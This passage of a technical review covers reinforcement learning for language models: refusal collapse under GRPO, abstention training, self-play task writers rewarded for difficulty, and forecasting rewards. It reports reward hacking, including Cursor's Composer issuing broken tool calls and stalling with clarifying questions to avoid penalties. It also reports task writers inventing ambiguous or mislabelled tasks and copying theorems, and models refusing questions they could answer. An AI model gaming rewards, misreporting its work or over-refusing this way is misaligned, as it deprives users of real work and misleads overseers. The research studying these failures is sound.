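This changes sign at p = 0.5 for any λ. Setting λ = 4.5 is meant to make the model refuse unless it has at least an 82% chance of being right. But on questions the model rarely answers, GRPO pushes it to answer whenever that chance is above 50%.

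On a question with a 70% chance of success, this push makes answers more common until groups often contain several. The intended penalty then takes effect again and makes answers less common. Che and colleagues show that the chance of answering settles at roughly 1/G, so the group size, G, determines how often the model answers. RLOO and Dr. GRPO keep the intended threshold because they don't divide by the standard deviation, but they don't prevent refusal collapse.

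Replacing groups whose attempts all score the same doesn't stop the model drifting towards refusal either. If the model answers one time in a thousand, all eight attempts are refusals in 99.2% of groups. DAPO would discard these groups and draw more, but the average push towards refusal per sampled attempt would stay the same. The KL penalty applies once per update, so it would act less often for the same number of attempts.

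### Collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using short factual questions and the mix described above. The model had to start with one of two words, which committed it to either answering or refusing. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't explain the results.

Che and colleagues followed 500 other questions that the model could answer reliably. Before training, the median chance that it would answer was 100%. After ten training steps it was below 1% in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was below 0.002%. The model was avoiding questions it could still answer. When forced to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. The researchers forced 256 attempts at each question, and for more than 430 of the 500 in every run, they could be confident that the success rate stayed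 above the 82% threshold throughout.

A control experiment shows that the refusals came from the reward signal on the hard questions. It used the same questions and the same random choices but removed that signal, leaving only the KL penalty on the hard questions. The median chance of answering the easy questions was then 100% at every check in all three runs. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero, compared with 108 in the control, and their KL penalty's gradient on the decision to answer had also nearly disappeared.

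A seven-billion-parameter model did better, though this result comes from a single run. Before training, when it had the option to refuse, the model answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Training again drove its median chance of answering close to zero within ten steps, and the median stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered to 100% between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean was only 65%, so the model was still avoiding many of these questions.

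Che and colleagues designed the training mix to meet the conditions for collapse and chose a harsh penalty. They used models from only one family and didn't test free-form refusals partway through a response. Their experiments show that this kind of training can make a capable model stop answering, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Where training to refuse has worked

In *TruthRL*, the best-known success, Wei and colleagues used GRPO with λ = 1 to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and refusals rose from about 8% to 24%.

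Most of these refusals seem warranted. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model refused 84.5% of the time. The version trained with only a right-or-wrong reward got 60.3% of all questions right and 39.5% wrong, so refusing lowered the main version's share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 20. Some of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

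The model also kept answering outside the subject it was trained on. On GSM8K, it solved 84.6% of the mathematics problems and refused 2.7%. Wei and colleagues compared it with R-Tuning, which uses supervised examples to teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems, although the original model had solved 83% of the full set. Refusal can therefore spread to answerable questions without any reinforcement learning, and comparing attempts seems to have limited that spread in this case.

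Wei and colleagues credit GRPO's group comparison with penalising refusals whenever a group contains a correct answer, but it doesn't always do so. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals has a mean of −0.5. The refusals score above that mean, so GRPO rewards them. The comparison pushes the model in the right direction only to the extent that the group's answers reflect the model's real chance of success.

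The checker also has to recognise correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers in *TruthRL* with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model refused about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the checker missing partly correct answers and subtler differences. Rejecting correct answers lowers the measured success rate, which can lead the model to refuse questions it should answer. For example, if the true success rate is 60% and the checker rejects a quarter of the correct answers, the measured rate is 45%, and refusing earns more reward on average than answering.

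In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice medical questions that had "I don't know" as an extra option. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they varied the reward for refusing, a. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being correct is greater than (1 + a)/2. Before this training, and without the "I don't know" option, the Granite model got 46.8% of questions right and the Qwen model 67.5%.

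| Reward for refusing | Threshold for answering | Granite: refused | Granite: correct | Qwen: refused | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

Each question had four real options, so a random guess was right a quarter of the time. At a reward of −0.5, refusing was never better than guessing, and neither model refused. Granite's refusals jumped when the threshold rose from 0.375 to 0.5, which took it above the model's average success rate of 46.8%. Qwen's average success rate stayed above the threshold throughout, though only just at the highest reward, and its refusals rose gradually. Che and colleagues' first condition predicts this pattern, but Jha and colleagues didn't set out to test that condition, and they evaluated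 the models on only about 100 questions.

Che and colleagues explain the success of *TruthRL* in a similar way. With λ = 1, standard-deviation scaling has no other penalty to erase, and questions that come with helpful documents may be easy enough for answering everything to gain points. The reported figures fit this explanation where the model had documents, but less well where it had none. Without documents, the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward answered every question and got only 42.8% right, so answering everything would have lost points at λ = 1. The *TruthRL* model still answered 55% of the questions. If its training questions were about as hard, the first condition for collapse held, yet the model didn't collapse. It may have been better than Che and colleagues' models at telling hard questions from easy ones, or training may have stopped before it collapsed.

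### Changing the advantage of a refusal

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on *TruthRL* by adjusting the advantage of refusals directly. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the GRPO advantage of every refusal, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. If a quarter of the answers are correct, each refusal's advantage rises by 0.5. If all of them are correct, it falls by 1.

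The paper presents this adjustment as a replacement for a fixed threshold that treats all questions as equally difficult. But the ordinary GRPO advantage already depends on the group's results, and with λ = 1 a refusal's advantage is positive when p̂ is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. The adjustment changes sign at the same point, so it strengthens the existing incentive to answer or refuse without moving the threshold. This could help when the model rarely answers. In a group with one correct answer and seven refusals, each refusal's advantage falls from −0.38 to −1.38. A group of only refusals still gives no signal, because there are no answers to calculate p̂ from.

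Pan and colleagues first tried putting 1 − 2p̂ into the reward itself. That raised the group mean on hard questions, which reduced the credit for the rare correct answers. Average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with *TruthRL*, so they moved the adjustment to the advantage.

The gains from *TIAR* are small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that include unanswerable questions, a Llama model trained with the adjustment had a higher F1 score than *TruthRL* on 17 of 31 datasets. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions refused with the share of refusals that were warranted. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would give the adjustment at least 17 wins more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was practically unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps, so *TIAR* gives stronger evidence that a model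 can learn to refuse without collapsing than that the adjustment helps.

### Do larger groups help?

A group can teach the model when to refuse only if it contains both answers and refusals. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, make this point about their own scoring rule. The rule gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for refusing, so the model should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds τ. If every attempt in a group is an answer, changing τ changes all the rewards by the same amount. Subtracting the group mean removes that change, so the model learns nothing about how heavily the rule penalises mistakes.

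In the mathematics experiments by Jha and colleagues, the Granite model seems to have refused too rarely to learn refusal from comparing attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, so almost no group contained a refusal. Afterwards, it never refused and got 34% of the problems wrong. Jha and colleagues got it to refuse by first training it on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". It then refused 39% of the problems, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66% without this step.

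Larger groups are more likely to contain a mixture. Terven and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model by sampling eight responses to each question and using them either as one group of eight or as two groups of four, so only the baseline differed. They used RLOO and tested the models on 2,000 trivia questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

With groups of four, the model answered 27.5% of the questions, and with groups of eight it answered 31.0%. The average score rose by 0.0083, but the 99% confidence interval ran from −0.0233 to +0.0343, and in one of the three pairs of runs the larger groups scored lower. We can't tell from this experiment whether larger groups help. Both versions also scored slightly below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question.

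### Always answer, and decide later what to show

Che and colleagues propose taking refusal out of training altogether. The model has to answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, a simple rule shows the answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). In their experiments the training score was

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term, known as the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the confidence and the result. On average it is smallest when c equals the true chance of being right. The model can't escape this score by refusing, so the learning signal doesn't die out as it does when the model stops answering.

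The 2Y term is needed because rewarding only honest confidence would give the model a reason to get worse. Without the term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports that accurately scores 0.91, because its results are easier to predict. With the term, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11. Che and colleagues show that any weight above 1 on correctness removes the incentive to get worse.

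Selecting answers by the 1.5-billion-parameter model's initial confidence reports would have shown only 47% of its answers to questions it could answer correctly more than 90% of the time. After training on the same mix as before, that share rose to between 78% and 81% in three runs, and it reached 98% in a single run with the seven-billion-parameter model. The reports came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state. Che and colleagues haven't tested confidence that the model states in words.

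Terven and colleagues obtained their best results with a related approach. They left the original model unchanged, had it answer each question, and trained a separate selector to estimate whether the answer was correct. The selector showed 30.9% of the answers to the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence showed 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The gain in average score was 0.0183, with a 99% interval from 0.0104 to 0.0259. But on a second set of questions the selector still did worse than refusing everything, so a confidence estimate learned on one kind of question may not work on another.

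This approach is like judging a hospital on all its heart attack patients instead of only those it chose to operate on. It suits short factual questions, because an answer that nobody sees does no harm. It would be harder to use with a coding agent that learns from real users, where a forced attempt could damage a user's files.

### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and can release an updated version about five hours later. They report that Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores on hard tasks.

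To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format. Its developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. For instance, if success scores +1 and failure −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty. Doctors have a similar reason to over-diagnose cardiogenic shock in states that leave those patients out of published death rates.

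A per-prompt baseline calculated from the remaining attempts would not reliably remove this incentive. If the model decided at the start whether to break its call, the effects on that decision would cancel, as they do when a group forms after the model has chosen its task. But a tool call often comes partway through a task, when the model may already have found out that the attempt is going badly. The baseline adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt but not for what the model has learned since it started, so a valid call at that point tends to lead to a below-average reward, and training makes valid calls less likely in those situations.

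The developers fixed the problem by keeping examples with broken tool calls and counting them as negative. If a broken call scores as badly as an ordinary failure, a genuine attempt with any chance of success is better on average.

Composer's other method, which was harder to spot, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers couldn't simply penalise every question, because asking is right when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the developers hadn't intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't give the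 new formula.

They also don't state which baseline or advantage calculation Cursor used. The incidents are therefore evidence that a model trained on outcomes can learn to avoid tasks it is likely to fail, but not evidence that GRPO failed.

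## Can rewarding difficulty make a model set itself harder tasks?

Rewarding difficulty can make a model write harder tasks for itself, but it also rewards tasks that look hard only because they are ambiguous, impossible or paired with a wrong answer key. The method therefore depends on checking that each task is valid. In coding and mathematics, where programs can do much of this checking, most of the gain seems to come from the extra practice rather than from the reward for difficulty.

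### The writer and the solver

In these systems, a writer produces a task, a solver attempts it several times, and the solver's success rate determines the writer's reward. The writer and solver can be two models, or one model given different prompts. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes this loop with an added data gate, a rule that decides whether a task enters the training pool.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write and to solve programming puzzles, with no human-written training tasks. In the simplest kind of puzzle, the writer produces a short Python program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. The training software runs each program twice, rejects any that crash, use certain risky packages or give two different results, and records the output of the rest as the correct answer.

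The writer's reward in *Absolute Zero* is one minus the solver's success rate, except that tasks the solver always or never solves earn nothing. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the success rate, so the reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. The formula in *Search Self-play* (2025) is one minus the success rate, with no exception for unsolved tasks.

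| Solver's success rate | One minus success rate | *Absolute Zero* | Peak at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula gives the highest reward to a task that nobody can solve. The other two give it no reward, which makes sense because a group of identical results provides no training signal for the solver. A task with a success rate of 0.1 earns almost the highest possible reward under one of these two formulas and a low reward under the other.

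In practice this disagreement is smaller, because the trainer has to estimate the success rate from a limited number of attempts. If a hard task happens to fail every time, it earns nothing. With n attempts, the average reward in *Absolute Zero* is

1 − p − (1 − p)^n

This is pass@n minus pass@1, the gain from having n attempts instead of one. With eight attempts, the task with a success rate of 0.1 earns 0.47 on average, slightly less than the 0.50 for the task with a success rate of 0.5, and the reward is highest at a success rate of about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 0.06, so increasing the number of attempts encourages the writer to make harder tasks.

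### Why each role needs its own baseline

The solver's attempts in a group all answer the same task, so comparing them removes the effect of the task's difficulty. The writer's attempts are different tasks, and the trainer wants to reward the differences in their difficulty. If the trainer compared each task's reward with the expected reward for that task, every task would score zero on average, as happens when a group forms after a model has chosen its task.

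*R-Zero* groups four questions written from the same instructions when training the writer, and five answers to one question when training the solver. Suppose the writer produces two tasks with success rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The peaked reward gives them 0.2 and 1, so the writer's baseline is 0.6 and the advantages are −0.4 and +0.4. The solver's baselines are 0.1 for the first task and 0.5 for the second, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.9 on the first and +0.5 on the second.

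*Absolute Zero* uses broader groups. It calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of three puzzle types and two roles. Because the trainer decides when to use each role, a single mean for both roles would only add noise, as a shared baseline does for easy and hard prompts.

The two rewards also have to stay separate. The objective in *Absolute Zero* adds them, with a weight λ on the solver's reward. If λ is 1, a task that the solver sometimes solves contributes (1 − p) + p = 1 whatever its difficulty, so neither writing better tasks nor solving them more often would raise the total. The actual algorithm avoids this by crediting each role only with its own reward.

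### How much does the difficulty reward add?

Training with *Absolute Zero* raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. But the solver would have improved with practice even without a reward for the writer. *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the writer, separates the effect of practice from that of the reward. Training only the solver raised coding accuracy from 46.6% to 55.0%, and adding the difficulty reward raised it to 56.9%. Mathematics accuracy rose from 40.5% to 48.0% without the difficulty reward and to 47.7% with it. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little, but most of the improvement did not need the difficulty reward.

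The results in *R-Zero* are more favourable. A four-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on mathematics before training, 45.0% after training on questions from an untrained writer, and 49.9% after training on questions from a trained one. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 48.6%, 52.1% and 53.7%.

The questions also seem to have become harder. The solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, 53% of the second round's and 47% of the third's. The original model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the same questions, a much less regular decline. Each set had only 200 questions.

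It is less clear which level of difficulty the reward should favour. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced the reward in *Absolute Zero* with one that peaks at one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper concludes that the gains in *R-Zero* probably come from other parts of that system.

### Invented difficulty

A writer can lower the solver's success rate without writing a harder task. The answer to "How many days are there from 3 March to 10 March?" is seven or eight, depending on whether both dates count. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the writer gets the maximum peaked reward, although the solver learns no mathematics from the question. A wrong answer key can have the same effect. If the solver gives the key's wrong answer one time in ten, the measured success rate is 0.1, and the reward in *Absolute Zero* could be as high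 as 0.9.

Hospitals and insurers gain in a similar way when they record patients as sicker than they are. The task writer has more freedom than they do, because it creates the task itself and can make it defective.

*R-Zero* is especially vulnerable to this problem because it has no independent answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and the "success rate" is the share of answers that match it. The writer is therefore rewarded when the solver's answers disagree, whatever the cause.

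Huang, Yu and colleagues checked these majority answers against those of stronger models. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the majority answers were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check using Gemini gave lower figures. The table shows the Gemini results for two versions of the system, one with separate models for the two roles and one with a single model for both.

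| Round | Separate models: labels correct | Separate models: solver's score | One model: labels correct | One model: solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The most common answer to a genuinely harder question is also more likely to be wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the writer was inventing difficulty. Nobody counted how many questions were ill-posed. *AERO* (2026) attributes a similar fall to harder questions, with only 35% of majority answers correct by the fifth round. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, the questions came from an existing dataset, and the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds even as the model moved on to harder questions. That method also used some correctly labelled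 examples, so the origin of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

*R-Zero* keeps only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. Removing this filter lowered the average score from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. But the question about dates would still pass this filter, because about five of its ten answers would agree.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why the solver eventually got worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 49% correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training on self-written data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases.

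### Paying only for valid tasks

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that the peaked reward invites ill-posed and unsolvable tasks. They use a validity gate, which multiplies the reward by one if the task passes a set of checks and by zero if it doesn't. Their writer produces some tasks freely and others from a "skill", a package of instructions, examples and small checking programs for one kind of task. A task written from a skill has to meet these conditions:

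- It has the required format.
- It passes the skill's checking programs.
- The solver's most common answer, out of ten attempts in the tool-use experiments, matches the writer's own.

The last condition catches many wrong answer keys, but it can reject genuinely hard tasks. If the solver gets a task right twice in ten attempts and makes the same mistake three times, the task fails the check. The condition can also miss errors that the writer and solver share, since both start as copies of the same model.

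The table shows average scores on tests in which models call software tools. "Unguided" training filters the tasks after the writer produces them but doesn't use skills.

| Model | Before training | Unguided | *Skill Self-Play* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 |

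The very large gains on the Ministral models probably come mostly from learning the required format, which these models often got wrong before training. The other models gained 1.2 to 4.3 points over unguided training. No comparison was possible on logic puzzles because the unguided writer couldn't produce enough valid puzzles to start training.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues also froze parts of the system for Qwen3-4B. Keeping the writer fixed lowered the score by 2.1 points. Measuring difficulty with the original solver instead of the current one lowered it by 3.0, and doing both lowered it by 3.2. So a writer needs an up-to-date measure of which tasks are hard for the solver. None of these tests removed only the validity gate, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from it.

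*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct check for tasks in simulated homes and phone apps. The writer has to complete its own task, and the software saves the final state. The solver succeeds if it reaches the same state. This rules out impossible tasks, but not vague ones. If the writer puts a cup in a particular cupboard and describes the task as "put the cup away", a sensible solver may choose another cupboard and fail. The filter checks that the writer interacted with every object named in the description, but not that the description specifies the final state.

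An agent with 30 billion parameters trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of phone-app tasks, compared with 62.7% for reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. Besides difficulty, the writer's reward included small bonuses for intermediate steps and varied actions.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, train a model to turn business problems into equations. The problem writer receives a reward only if established optimisation software finds an optimal solution to the problem. The reward then depends on the structure of the equations, such as how many constraints share variables, rather than on the solver's success rate. A badly worded description could still make the solver fail, but that failure would not directly increase the writer's reward. They report that this reward worked better than one based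 on the success rate.

### Predicting difficulty with a probe

Measuring success rates is slow when one attempt takes tens of minutes, as it can in software engineering. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces these attempts with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a task. The solver first attempts a large set of written tasks, and the probe learns from the results to predict which tasks the solver will get right one, two or three times in eight attempts. During the writer's training, valid tasks receive the probe's score and invalid ones receive a fixed penalty.

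The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, so the writer can raise its score only by changing the task, not its own internal activity. For programming puzzles, the share of tasks in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with a three-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% with a seven-billion-parameter solver. Wolf and colleagues confirmed these figures with real attempts. Part of the improvement comes from writing fewer broken tasks. With the smaller solver, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid tasks, the share in the target range rose from about 15% to 22%.

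The writer reached only 14.0% when trained with real solver attempts instead of the probe, and this took 53,700 attempts, compared with 22,600 to create the probe's training data. The probe's advantage is surprising because the probes were only 59% to 66% accurate when both classes counted equally, and guessing would give 50%. One possible reason is that the probe gives every valid task a graded score, while a small number of real attempts often gives several tasks the same reward.

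The writer also learned to repeat the kinds of task the probe scored highly. With the smaller solver, about 74% of the writer's puzzles involved sorting or ordering, up from 32% before training. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this to 69%, but also reduced the share of tasks in the target range to 17.3%. With the larger solver, the most common topic fell from 67% to 54% of tasks, and the share in the target range fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. In a small further test, a second probe trained on the first one's mistakes kept most of the gain without the same loss of variety.

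In software engineering, the writer introduces bugs into real programs. In a single run, the share of its tasks within a slightly different target range of difficulty rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on programs it had not seen in training. The solver stayed fixed in all these experiments, so they show that the writer can aim at a chosen difficulty, but not that a solver learns more from the resulting tasks.

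### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

A trainer could instead reward the writer for learning progress, the change in success rate that Gaven and colleagues used to select goals in a text game. This removes the reward for impossible tasks and random disagreement, but not for arbitrary answers. If the answer key to the question about dates always counts both days, the solver can learn that convention and raise its success rate from 0.5 to 1.

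Gaven and colleagues counted the absolute change in performance, so that the model also returned to goals it was forgetting. A task-writing model rewarded this way could score well by writing tasks that make the solver worse, so its reward should count only improvement.

A newly written task has no record from which to calculate progress, so Gaven and colleagues' method predicts success from the goal's text. On goals it had never seen, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. For the hardest kind of goal, its error was 0.30. Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals while the model was learning that hardest kind. With their method, the model kept practising similar new goals and did about as well as it did with a method that used categories defined by experts.

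Progress can also be measured on a separate set of trusted problems. SOAR, a method from 2026 described in *CompassPlay*, trains a copy of the solver on a group of the task writer's problems and rewards the writer according to how much the copy improves on the trusted set. This takes a lot of compute. In a reimplementation for *CompassPlay*, each step required 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. The model finished below its starting accuracy, but this was a single run that differed from the original method in several ways.

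*CompassPlay* estimates the same gain without training a copy. It calculates the direction in which the solver's parameters would move if it learned the correct solution to the written task, and the direction that would help on the reference problems. For a small step of size η,

fall in error on reference problems ≈ η · g(task) · g(reference)

Here g(task) and g(reference) are the gradients of the solver's error on the two sets of solutions. The writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A larger gradient alone can't raise it. The writer can earn this reward only with tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

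With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, coding accuracy rose to 58.4%, 1.5 points higher than with the difficulty reward. Mathematics accuracy rose to 50.4%, a gain of 2.65 points, but this gain is less certain because the three runs varied so much. The method also takes about a third longer per step. When each method had about 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 points in mathematics.

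In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the writer gamed the reward in a new way. It saw a theorem and had to write a related one, with the original theorem's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem, and at one point 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept the rate of near-copies below 0.5% later in training.

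The corrected method needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to match the difficulty reward's final total of 2,010 solved theorems, but by the end of training it had solved only slightly more, at 2,031. Each method had one run. A reward for novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so the alignment with the reference did help.

### Which remedies need a reliable checker?

The validity gates need the most checking, because a program, a simulated environment or a trustworthy answer key must verify every task. *CompassPlay* also needs suitable reference problems and a verified solution to each task it rewards. The probe needs solver results only once, when the trainer collects its data, but a faulty checker then would train the probe to favour faulty tasks. The probe also works alongside a separate validity check.

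When the writer is rewarded only for how much its tasks improve the solver's performance on trusted problems with known answers, some of the tasks it writes can be wrong. The trusted problems still need a checker, and they have to represent what the trainer wants the solver to learn.

Penalties for repetition need no answer key. Removing the repetition penalty from *R-Zero* lowered its mathematics score by 3.3 points. *G-Zero* (2026) uses such a penalty for open-ended questions, which have no answer key. One model writes a question and a hint, and its reward is larger the more the hint changes the other model's response. Long-winded hints could produce a large change without being useful, so *G-Zero* also penalises length. Neither penalty measures whether the new response is better.

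Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that most self-play research concerns tasks with checkable answers. They call difficulty "ill-defined" for tasks such as creative writing, because these have no success rate from which to calculate it.

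## Can the adjustment work when each case happens only once?

The adjustment can work for a one-off case if the trainer can use the outcome to score many answers. An election happens only once, but the trainer can score eight forecasts against its result and compare them with one another. If the outcome depends on what the model does, as when a user follows its advice, only one attempt gets a result. The trainer then has to predict how well the model should have done, and a model that can choose its cases gains from errors in that prediction.

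### One outcome or one attempt

A group-relative advantage requires several attempts at the same case from the same starting point. A mathematics problem allows this because it doesn't change after the first attempt. Forecasting usually allows it because a forecast has little or no effect on the event. The trainer can collect eight forecasts today, wait for the result and score them all. The forecasts share the same luck because they are scored against the same outcome, like the paired attempts in Sakib's experiments.

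Suppose a coding agent shows a user one edit and the user accepts it. Nobody learns how the user would have reacted to seven other edits, and a user who has seen one edit no longer starts from the same point. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message routed to one unit, where the result shows whether that unit was the right one but not which other unit would have been. Cursor's training on users' reactions has this limit, and Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy enough to require large batches. Pairing can't help because, as Sakib notes, it can't match randomness outside the trainer's control.

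A trainer can even repeat a forecast of a past event, provided the model sees only what people knew at the time. Hiding later news isn't always enough. A question such as "Will this happen before June?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so a set of already closed questions contains too many yeses. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, therefore tested their models only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

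In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid hindsight by training on live events. Their system stores four forecasts for each question, looks up the result the next day and updates the model. Over eight days, this improved the accuracy and calibration of three small models. But the system discarded about 36% of questions because their results weren't available at the scheduled time. This could bias the training unless the discarded questions turn out yes about as often as the rest.

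### Training on resolved forecasts

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability p̂. Its reward was the negative Brier score,

R = −(p̂ − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so honest probabilities earn the most on average. The model went through the questions once, in order of date, because a second pass would have taught it the answers. It made four forecasts of each question. Turtel and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with two methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. Modified GRPO only subtracts the group mean, like Dr. GRPO, and ReMax, in their version, subtracts a learned prediction of the reward.

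They dropped the division because it removes information about the size of a mistake. An overconfident forecast scores slightly higher when it is right and much lower when it is wrong, and a model needs training that reflects that difference to learn sensible probabilities. The table shows a group of two forecasts, 80% and 95%, for an event whose true probability is 80%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
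|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Reward for forecasting 95% | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | −0.1825 |
| Advantage of the 95% forecast, no division | +0.019 | −0.131 | −0.011 |
| Advantage of the 95% forecast, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Without the division, training correctly favours the 80% forecast. Dividing makes every win count as +1 and every loss as −1, so training favours the bolder forecast because it wins more often. The division therefore changes which answer is best, whereas when rewards are simply right or wrong, it changes how much each prompt counts but a correct answer is still best.

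Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out the effect for large groups and any number of possible outcomes. If q(k) is the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and σ(k) is the spread of the scores that the model's forecasts would get if k happened, then dividing makes training aim for probabilities proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

If the model's forecasts cluster around the correct 80%, their scores vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by this spread moves the target from 80% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the target moves to about 98%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

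Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already seen this drift in a simulation with 20 categories of yes-or-no questions. GRPO training pushed forecasts to the highest available probability for every category with a true rate above one half, and to the lowest for every category below it. The calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 with RLOO. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with RLOO, PPO or GRPO without the division. Accuracy was 67% to 68% with all four methods, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

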